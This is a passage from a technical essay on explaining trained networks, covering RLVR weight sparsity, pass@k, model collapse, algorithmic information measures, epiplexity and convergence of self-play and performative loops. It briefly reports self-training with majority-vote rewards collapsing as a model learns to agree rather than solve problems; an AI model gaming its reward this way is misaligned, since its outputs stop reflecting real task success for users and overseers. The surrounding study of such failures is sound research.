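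Later work disputes how much of this sparsity is real. Most large models store weights in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so the smallest possible change depends on the size of the weight. Mukherjee and colleagues instead used a fixed threshold and ignored any difference up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected for this and found that between 36% and 92% of weights stayed the same. The lowest figures came from ProRL, an unusually long training run by Nvidia that changed more than 60% of the weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the number of changed weights grows as training continues.

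Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain how rounding hides small weight updates. In their experiments, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same BF16 value. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, while a typical update at their learning rate is 0.000003, so the change takes about 26 updates in the same direction. Training programs keep a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate, so the share of weights that appear unchanged partly reflects how far training has gone and how coarsely the weights are stored.

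The location of the changes is less arbitrary. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Within one block of the network, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the base model largely determines where changes become visible. *Sparsity Curse* finds less agreement in the direction of the changes. It also locates most of them in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly.

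Because of the rounding, recording a run takes little storage. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the values that changed from one version to the next, which reduces the data for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes. The receiving computer reconstructs the exact BF16 weights. At that rate, all 400 versions from one of their runs would fit in about 56 gigabytes plus one full copy, instead of 5.6 terabytes, so anyone studying how the structure formed could keep every step.

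### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The size of the change doesn't settle whether the loop creates abilities that the base model lacked. Researchers usually test this with pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts looks incapable of it in a single try, but its pass@256 is 72%.

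Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with RLVR do better on the first attempt, but their base models often solve more problems when both get many attempts. They concluded that the successful reasoning was already in the base model. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), learning from a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems solved.

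Training can make a model stop solving a problem that it previously solved only rarely. If the model succeeds once in 200 attempts, 92% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer. Those groups provide no training signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which training can lock in a wrong approach before any attempt uses the rare correct one.

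In ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions solved some tasks that its base model failed however often it tried. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row and found that some became solvable during training. This result alone is weak evidence of a new ability, because a model with a success rate of one in a thousand would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence, because training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it. The losses that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from training too long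 on problems the model could already solve.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results: training makes the model more reliable at steps the base model could already do, which brings long solutions within practical reach. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts.

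The dispute is therefore largely about how many attempts should count. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in principle the base model could produce every solution. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals instead and reports that training changed the distribution of final outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. This test is narrow, but if the result held more widely, an explanation of the base model's individual steps would still apply after training and would only need to add which steps had become more likely. That addition would not be enough for a long training run that builds new steps on earlier new ones.

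### When nothing outside checks the answers

A loop can replace the verifier with a majority vote among the model's own answers, as R-Zero does. In the example with the answers 12, 12, 15 and 9, the majority is right, so the rewards are the same as before. If the answers were 15, 15, 15 and 12, the update would strengthen the mistake. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded agreement with the majority. Performance improved at first but suddenly collapsed after longer training, because the model had learned to give consistent answers instead of solving the problems.

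The formula for the advantage shows that such a loop can end at a useless fixed point. A model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with the majority, so all its rewards are equal and all its advantages are zero. Apart from the penalty term, the update then leaves the model unchanged. With a real verifier, the same model would earn a reward only when the correct answer was 1.

Training on generated text without scoring it can make later models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a language model on text written by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the text later degenerated. Rare words can disappear by chance. If a word makes up one in a thousand words and a model writes a thousand words, there is a 37% chance that the word never appears. A successor that only counts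 words would then give it a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it.

This result depends on replacing the old data in each generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human text and added the generated text to it, and the models did not collapse. A verifier also helps by rejecting wrong answers, but it can't bring back a correct approach that no longer appears in any attempt. The loss of rare solutions under RLVR therefore resembles a mild form of collapse.

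It is still unclear whether a model trained on its own attempts can keep improving for long without an external check. *G-Zero* reports gains from internal feedback alone. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), however, describes data quality and stability as basic problems for such systems, because most language tasks lack the clear rules of a board game.

### A small change and a short explanation

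The 13-number experiment puts a strict limit on what one loop can have added. The model made 90,000 attempts, but everything it learned from them fits into 208 bits, given the base model and the fixed random matrices. More rounds of training could not increase this figure. Explaining such a model therefore means explaining at most 208 bits from the loop, plus a base model that learned from fixed data.

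But these 208 bits don't explain the change in behaviour by themselves, because the 13 numbers affect behaviour only through the billions of weights they adjust. Similarly, an instruction such as "check every step before answering" is short, but predicting its effect requires knowing how well the model can check a step. A small change to the weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Explaining Δ*w* may therefore require explaining much of the base model, including parts that had little influence before the change.

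Finding an explanation can take a lot of work even when the amount of information is small. As with AlphaZero, the external input in principle determines DeepSeek-R1-Zero's final weights, but recovering the weights from that input means generating 5.3 million answers again, because each update depends on the text of the answers as well as their scores. A count of bits does not include this computation, whereas epiplexity, a measure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

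## A short program with a long running time

AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of weights, yet the rules of chess, the training code and a random seed determine all of them. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in the weights comes from, since by both standard theories of information the weights contain almost none.

In Claude Shannon's theory, information is uncertainty about which of several possible outcomes occurred, and a deterministic calculation can't add any. If a 64-bit seed is the only thing that varies between runs, the final weights contain at most 64 bits of Shannon information, however long training lasts. The replay claim takes its purest form in the other theory, algorithmic information theory, which applies to single objects rather than probabilities.

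### What a replay program delivers

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

*U* is a universal computer, which can run any program, and |*p*| is the length of program *p* in bits. Switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. For AlphaZero's final weights *w*, the training program sets an upper limit:

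$$K(w) \le |\text{rules}| + |\text{training code}| + |\text{seed}| + c$$

The constant *c* covers the instructions that join the parts. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole program takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, and that the network has 20 million weights of 32 bits each. The program is then 6,400 times shorter than the 640 million bits it produces. This comparison assumes that the training run can be repeated exactly.

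The program is a nearly complete description of the network, because running it produces the exact weights, which determine the network's response to any position. But it provides no way to predict the network's behavior with less computation than running it takes. To find out how often the network wins after losing its queen, one would have to replay the whole training and then still play test games and count the wins.

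Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, also doesn't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. It is low for the initial weights too, because a seed and a short random number generator produce them. It hardly changes during training, because the program needs only an update's number to produce the weights at that point, and any number up to 700,000 fits into 20 bits. The program does have to run longer to produce the weights from later updates.

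### Adding the running time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p,\,t}\{\,|p| + \log_2 t : U(p) = x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}$$

If the 100,000-bit program runs for 10²³ steps, also an illustrative figure, the base-2 logarithm of its running time is about 76, and Kt is about 100,076 bits. A run ten times as long would add only 3.3 bits. One extra byte of code adds as much to Kt as a 256-fold increase in running time, so Kt barely reflects how long the replay takes.

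The logarithm makes sense for someone searching among unknown programs, because each additional bit of length doubles the number of candidates, which adds as much work as doubling the time spent on each. Someone who already has AlphaZero's training program doesn't need to search, but still has to run all 10²³ steps.

Logical depth measures the running time itself. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes the idea, which he introduced in 1988, as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. Imagine feeding random bits to a universal computer as its program. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that it outputs *x* and stops, and *P*ₜ(*x*) the probability that it does so within *t* steps. The string *x* is *t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence if

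$$\frac{P_t(x)}{P(x)} < 2^{-b}$$

With *b* = 20, programs that finish within *t* steps contribute less than a millionth of the total probability. A string of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program prints it. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because no program for it is shorter than one that simply contains the string and prints it. The second million digits of pi may be deep, but nobody had proved this when Bennett wrote.

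AlphaZero's weights look like a good candidate for depth. The known short program, which repeats the training, is slow. The obvious fast program contains all the weights, so it is so long that a random program would almost never match it. The weights are therefore deep unless some other fast program is about as short as the training program. Old rocks took a long time to form, but Bennett says they aren't deep, because a computer could quickly simulate their uneventful ageing. Parts of a long training run might be uneventful in the same way. If depth is hard to prove even for the digits of pi, anyone is unlikely to prove it for AlphaZero soon.

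Bennett also describes a "slow growth law", by which no quick process turns a shallow object into a deep one. If AlphaZero's weights are deep, no quick process can produce them from the rules of chess, which supports the replay claim for someone who has only the rules. But someone who has the finished weights already has a deep object, so the law doesn't rule out deriving an explanation from them quickly.

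Depth still doesn't measure how hard a network's behaviour is to explain. *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), an essay that restates the idea of depth, treats an object's shortest program as the most plausible explanation of how the object arose. Predicting what a network does is a different task. If AlphaZero's designers had stored a million digits from far into pi's decimal expansion in weights that never affect a move, they might have made the network deeper without making its chess any harder to explain.

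Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, aims to separate structure from accident. In a simple version, one looks for a set *S* of strings in which *x* is a typical member:

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_S\{\,K(S) : K(x \mid S) > \log_2 |S| - c\,\}$$

Here |*S*| is the number of strings in the set, and *K*(*x* | *S*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when given *S*. The condition means that, once *S* is known, picking out *x* takes nearly as many bits as picking out a random member. For a string of coin tosses, *S* can be the set of all strings of the same length, which has a short description, so sophistication is low. For AlphaZero, *S* could contain every network that the training code can produce, across all seeds. The rules and code would then describe the structure, and the seed would determine the accidental details.

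This split is sensible, but it limits the structure in AlphaZero's weights to about 100,000 bits, because the definition doesn't limit computing time. Simply adding a time limit doesn't help. Koppel's version describes *x* with a program and some data, and the program must stop on every possible input. This rules out a general-purpose interpreter, which would run forever on some data. With a time limit, however, an interpreter with a built-in timer always stops, so all the content can move into the data. Finzi and colleagues show that the program part then has the same small size for every string, structured or not. ARC's overview says that time-bounded sophistication can be defined by analogy with time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The straightforward analogy fails, though the overview also refers readers to Finzi and colleagues for a fuller treatment.

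### Structure for an observer with limited computing

Epiplexity starts from data and an observer with a time limit *T*. The observer chooses a program that assigns probabilities to the data, and the best choice minimizes the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with it:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\}$$

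$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^\star(X)]$$

*X* is the data, treated as a random variable, and 𝒫ₜ is the set of programs that run within the time limit. The epiplexity *S* is the length of the selected program. The time-bounded entropy *H* measures how much of the data that program cannot predict.

Suppose the data consist of a million bits. A 100-bit program that treats them as coin tosses needs 1,000,100 bits in total. A 5,000-bit program that finds some patterns might encode the data in 600,000 bits, for a total of 605,000. A 50,000-bit program might reduce the data to 580,000 bits, but the total rises to 630,000. The 5,000-bit program gives the smallest total, so epiplexity is 5,000 bits and time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits.

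Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity distinguish the random bits behind a network's initial weights from learned structure. If a cryptographically secure generator expands a short seed into *n* bits, no efficient observer without the seed can tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to *n* and its epiplexity is close to a constant, although its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny.

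The proofs about structure are much weaker. They show that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a billion bits, that logarithm is only about 30. The evidence that computation can create large amounts of structure comes mainly from experiments.

One experiment used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier, and estimated epiplexity and entropy for 100 million tokens of the later rows.

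- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state. The pattern moves one place to the right and inverts at every step, so after 48 steps it is the original pattern shifted by 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Under rule 30, a cell's next state is its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on. The models made no progress. Entropy was at its maximum, with practically no epiplexity.
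- Under rule 54, a cell changes state if at least one neighbour is on. The models kept improving slowly as they received more computing. Entropy was moderate and epiplexity high.

The three generating programs have nearly the same length and running time, so neither *K* nor Kt explains the difference. A short program that runs for a long time can produce structure, noise or something trivial, so the amount of computation used to train AlphaZero is no evidence that its weights contain much structure. The network's strong play in positions that didn't occur in training is better evidence.

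### Why less computing can require more structure

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, much like the "gliders" in the Game of Life. An observer with enough computing power can ignore these patterns and apply the rule step by step. An observer who can't compute every step has to recognize the patterns, learn their speeds and know what happens when they meet. The second observer needs a longer program to describe the same system.

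Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one with less computing than the other. Both need about the same amount of structure for a single step of the system, but the observer with less computing needs more for many steps, and the gap grows without limit as the system gets larger. They tested the idea on rule 54 with 64 steps, but have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

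Some models predicted the final row directly. Others first wrote out the row after every fourth step, which split the task into 16 easier predictions. With a small compute budget, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly became better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the rule itself, which is short, and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage.

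This drop seems unusual. Finzi and colleagues expect more computing to reveal more structure in natural data at realistic budgets. They also suspect, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictive program can be than the program that generated the data.

In chess, the counterpart of simulating every step is minimax, which follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. The program is short. It is practical for noughts and crosses, where there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, but it would take impossibly long for chess. A player without that much computing power needs substitutes such as piece values, openings and tactical patterns. AlphaZero's training used computation to produce such substitutes, and on this account that computation is the source of the information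 in its weights.

However, minimax does not explain AlphaZero, because a program that plays perfectly can't predict the network's mistakes. AlphaZero's own training program comes closest to simulating it exactly. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. The rules of chess and DeepMind's algorithm are public, but they help in this way only if the observer also has enough computing power to run the training. The amount of structure an explanation has to include therefore depends on the computing power of whoever uses it.

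### Measuring structure by repeating training

Measuring epiplexity requires knowing the length of a good program, which can be much shorter than a list of all of a network's weights. Finzi and colleagues use two shorter codes, both of which reconstruct a network by training it again.

Prequential coding records the training data in a compressed form. Before each example *Z*ᵢ, the current network predicts it, and the code stores only the bits needed to correct the prediction. The decoder starts from the same initial weights, recovers the example, trains on it and continues. This code contains both the data and the final network *P*ₘ. To estimate the network's share, one subtracts the bits that the final network would need for the same examples:

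$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_i \big(\log_2 1/P_i(Z_i) - \log_2 1/P_M(Z_i)\big)$$

If five examples take 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits during training and 3 bits each with the final network, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

The estimate isn't rigorous. Both code lengths are upper limits, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. The argument behind the subtraction also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. In self-play, the early games come from weak versions of the network, and the final network may predict those versions' moves worse than they did themselves, which would make some terms negative.

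Requential coding avoids the first two problems. A student network learns from examples generated by a teacher, usually a series of checkpoints from ordinary training. At each step, the code grows by roughly the difference, in bits, between the teacher's predictions and the student's. The decoder repeats the student's training without the teacher, so the running time is known. But it recovers the student's weights rather than the teacher's, and encoding requires teacher checkpoints that were saved or can be recreated. The method also takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. Prequential estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

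Both methods are limited to one type of network and a limited set of settings, whereas the definition covers all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues think the resulting errors rarely change which of two datasets has more structure. Their measurements cover cellular automata, text, images, video and recorded chess games, but not AlphaZero's self-play.

Even an exact figure would only be a length, and would not show what the structure is. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as static, because it measures how much structure is present regardless of how learning reaches it. The codes are also inconvenient for steering training towards more structure, since according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither naturally gives gradient descent a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch.

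### A series of programs

ARC's 2026 overview suggests keeping several descriptions of AlphaZero rather than one. The first would be the short training program, and each later program would be longer but take less time to run. Together they might serve as advice, which is extra information about a network's structure that ARC could give to its mechanistic estimators, which predict behaviour from the weights. In the table, the first and last programs use the illustrative figures from above, and the middle one is hypothetical.

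| Program | Length in bits | Steps to produce the weights | Kt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, training code and seed | 100,000 | 10²³ | 100,076 |
| A longer, faster program | 50 million | 10¹⁹ | 50,000,063 |
| List of the weights | 640 million | 10⁹ | 640,000,030 |

The training program has the lowest Kt, so minimizing Kt leads to a replay of the training. A list of the weights is fast to run but explains nothing. If the proposal works, the useful information lies between these two. AlphaZero's saved training data can't serve as this middle option because they take up far more space than the weights. A requential code comes closer because it can be shorter than the weights and doesn't require generating the original data again, but it produces a similar network, not the same one.

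The cellular automata suggest how much such a series might vary. For rule 15, one program is both short and fast because it only shifts the row. For rule 30, the experiment showed nothing useful between simulating every step and storing the answers. For rule 54, an observer could make better predictions without a full simulation by using larger catalogues of moving patterns and their collisions. If AlphaZero resembles rule 54, there may be many useful descriptions between its training program and its weights, but any parts of it that resemble rule 30 may have no explanation that takes less computation than a replay.

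The programs might not have to reproduce the exact weights. ARC imagines each one as a compute-limited form of sophistication, which would describe a collection of networks in which AlphaZero is typical. Some of ARC's estimators already work well on average for networks with random weights. A trained network is very unusual among those, but it might become an ordinary case once the estimator is given the right collection to compare it with.

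The overview gives no method for finding the longer, faster programs. ARC suspects a connection with watching structure form during training, which might yield the same descriptions, but doesn't fully understand this connection. ARC also says this part of the agenda contains "a lot of half-baked thoughts", because it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. It would consider good toy examples on simple models of computation a big step forward, and continued failure to find them "a huge red flag".

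## When the outcome can be described without the path that led to it

We can predict that a marble will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl without knowing where it entered. Likewise, if every run of a training loop ends with the same policy, the task and the update rule determine that policy, and an explanation can leave out the training.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, discussed explanations of this kind. The standard example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 100 males and 300 females has 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females two. Parents who produce more sons get more grandchildren, so an inherited tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers are equal. If males outnumber females, producing daughters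 is the advantage for the same reason. The population would have reached equal numbers through many different histories, so its actual history adds little to the explanation.

According to Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, an explanation that shows an end point is the best available must also describe the constraints correctly and give a sound reason why the system moves towards that point. One of Rice's examples is a calculation of how long male dung flies should copulate, given that longer copulation fertilizes more eggs but leaves less time to find other females. The calculated optimum was 41 minutes, while real flies averaged 36. The optimum accounts for most of the observed figure, but something else must explain the five-minute difference. Similarly, a trained network does not play perfectly, and an explanation of its behaviour must also cover its mistakes.

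Many philosophers object that an explanation must describe actual causes, which an equilibrium explanation may leave out. Rice disagrees and argues that causal details can even make an explanation worse. This dispute matters less if an explanation only has to predict behaviour, because a correct account of the end point can do that without listing causes.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

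Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose a learner's policy is a table with one move for each pile size. In every round of training, the learner tries each legal move at each pile size and finishes the game against a copy of itself, with both sides following the current table. The learner replaces a move in the table only if it loses and another move wins, and it then picks the smallest winning move.

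The learner starts by always taking as many stones as it can:

| Stones in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting table | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
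| After round 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

With five stones, taking three leaves two, and the copy takes both. Taking one leaves four, the copy takes three, and the learner gets the last stone. The entry for five therefore changes to one. With six stones, taking one also wins in round 1, but only because the copy then plays badly from five. In round 2 the copy plays correctly from five, so taking one from six no longer wins, and the entry for six changes to two. After round 4 the table stops changing, which makes it a fixed point.

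A learner that starts by always taking one stone follows a different path. After round 1 it takes one stone from odd piles and two from even piles. After round 2 its table is 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, and the table doesn't change after that.

Both final tables follow the rule "leave a multiple of four" wherever this is possible. A short induction shows why the rule works for every pile size. A player who faces no stones has lost, because the opponent took the last one. Now suppose that, for all piles smaller than *n*, the player to move loses with best play at multiples of four and can win at all others. There are two possibilities for *n*:

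- If *n* = 4*k* + *r*, with *r* equal to 1, 2 or 3, taking *r* stones leaves 4*k*, and the opponent loses. Any other move leaves a pile from which the opponent can win.
- If *n* = 4*k*, every move leaves a pile that isn't a multiple of four, and the opponent can win.

The rule therefore holds for *n* as well, and so for every pile.

The induction also shows why the learner reaches correct play. Once it plays correctly from all piles smaller than *n*, its trial games from *n* have the right results, and the next round corrects the entry for *n*. A pile of one has only one legal move, so its entry is right from the start, and the entry for *n* is right after at most *n* − 1 rounds. The learner could also update one pile at a time in any order, as long as it keeps returning to every pile. But if it learned only from piles that came up in its own games, it might never correct the others, and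 the rule would predict those entries wrongly.

For a pile of a million stones, training might take many rounds, while the rule needs one division by four. But the rule doesn't predict the whole table. At four stones, one learner takes three and the other takes one. At eight, the first takes two and the other takes one. Every move from these piles loses, so training had no reason to prefer one. The first learner's move at eight stones is left over from round 2, when the copy still played badly from six. Anyone who wants to predict the whole table needs to know these entries, but can copy them from the finished table without knowing about round 2.

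### Why some loops have a single end point

The stone game is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For every finite game of this kind, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives

$$\max_x \min_y\, x^\top A\, y \;=\; \min_y \max_x\, x^\top A\, y \;=\; v$$

The matrix *A* lists the result for each pair of complete plans, and *x* and *y* are the probabilities with which the players choose their plans. The value *v* is both the most that one player can guarantee and the least the other can hold them to. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. A game can have several equilibria, but they all have the value *v*. They are also interchangeable, so if two separate runs each find an equilibrium, one player's strategy from the first run and the other's from the second also form one.

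*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and memory. However, some self-play loops circle around the solution forever without reaching it. The solution also isn't necessarily short. Chess has one, but nobody knows whether perfect play leads to a win or a draw, let alone a rule for it as simple as "leave a multiple of four".

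Contraction is a common way to prove that a loop reaches its end point. Value iteration, a basic method of reinforcement learning, repeatedly recalculates the value *V* of every position from the values of the positions that can follow:

$$(TV)(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) - \kappa\, V(s') \,\big]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward for action *a*, *s*′ is the position the opponent then faces, and κ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If two tables of values differ by at most 1 anywhere, the recalculated tables differ by at most κ. Repeating this brings any two starting tables together:

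$$\lVert T^k V - T^k V' \rVert_\infty \le \kappa^k\, \lVert V - V' \rVert_\infty$$

With κ = 0.5, less than a millionth of the starting difference remains after 20 rounds, since 0.5²⁰ is 1/1,048,576. With κ = 0.99, it takes 1,375 rounds to shrink the difference that much. The limit is the same for every starting point, so an explanation doesn't have to include where a run began.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for loops in which a model changes its own training data. Let *G*(*w*) be the weights with the lowest average loss on the data that weights *w* produce. The theorem has three conditions:

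- **Sensitivity.** If the weights change by a distance *d*, the data distribution moves by at most ε*d*. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the weights or in the example.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, like a bowl with no flat areas.

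Together they give

$$\lVert G(w) - G(w') \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert w - w' \rVert$$

If the weights change by 1, the data move by at most ε. This changes the gradient by at most εβ, so the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature of at least γ moves by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single fixed point. For example, ε = 0.1, β = 10 and γ = 2 give a factor of 0.5, and again less than a millionth of the starting difference remains after 20 rounds. In the coin example from the beginning, the factor was 0.25, so ten rounds are enough for the same reduction.

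Without these conditions, even a simple loop can fail to settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no fixed point exists.

External data make convergence easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the factor shrinks to (1 − α)εβ/γ. A loop with a factor of 1.5 has no guarantee of convergence, but if 60% of its data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.6. If the external data change, the fixed point moves with them.

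A fixed point also isn't necessarily the best policy. In the coin example, retraining leads to a weight of about 0.267, but a weight of 0.4 has the lowest loss when its influence on the coin is taken into account. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the worst possible point. So "the network does this because it is the best thing to do" can be a false explanation of a fixed point. The explanation has to include the update rule as well as the task.

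### Where the guarantees stop for deep networks

Deep networks don't meet the conditions of these theorems because their loss isn't strongly convex in the weights. Swapping two units inside a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. If the loss were strongly convex, the weights halfway between these two equally good sets would be better than both, which is generally untrue. The final weights therefore can't be unique, but the final behaviour might be. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves convergence for a model's predictions instead of its weights, though the result still requires conditions on the loss and the data.

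Smoothness is also a problem, since a network multiplies many layers of weights together and no single β covers all possible weights. Sensitivity can be very high in a long game. If the versions before and after an update agree 99% of the time at each move, the chance that they agree on all 80 moves of a game is only about 45%.

Other conditions also fail. The value-iteration argument assumes a separate table entry for each position, but in a network, correcting the value of one position can make the values of others less accurate. Training also takes small steps on limited samples rather than finding the best weights in each round. Perdomo and colleagues have versions of their theorem for gradient steps and finite samples, but both require lower sensitivity, and with finite samples the weights only stay near the fixed point.

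*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails, though a loop may still converge. AlphaZero's independent runs reached similar strength, which is some evidence of a common outcome, but players of similar strength can have different weaknesses.

A strong agent can also be far from equilibrium. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play on a two-player version of Diplomacy. They proved that a simplified, table-based form of their algorithm converges to an equilibrium, but DORA itself used neural networks. It scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. They then trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of DORA, and it won 90.5% of its games. An agent at equilibrium, playing both sides equally often, would have held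 any opponent to 50%. The equilibrium helps explain DORA's strength but doesn't predict the weaknesses that the opponent found.

### Games with many end points

In other games, the task doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten identical levers and score a point if they choose the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one lever and scores every time. Any of the ten works equally well, so two agents from separate training runs choose the same lever only about one time in ten.

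Hanabi poses the same difficulty in a much more complex game. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and together they try to lay out cards in five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so players benefit from giving them extra meanings.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design. They then paired each agent with itself and with the other agents trained by the same method:

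| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with another run |
|---|---|---|
| SAD, a self-play method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one pairing of SAD agents, a hint of the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to the player who gave it and "play your second card" to the player who received it. Not all self-play agents coordinate this poorly. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent that scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seeds. How well agents coordinate depends on the training method and the network design as well as chance.

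Other-Play removes some of the arbitrary choices by randomly relabelling the colours for each player during training. A rule such as "red means play your first card" then stops working, because what one player sees as red may be blue to the other. In the lever game, suppose one lever gives a reward of only 0.9 and the other nine give 1. If both agents choose at random among the nine, their average reward is 0.11, so Other-Play leads them both to the 0.9 lever, the only one they can identify independently. The game's description and the training method again determine the outcome.

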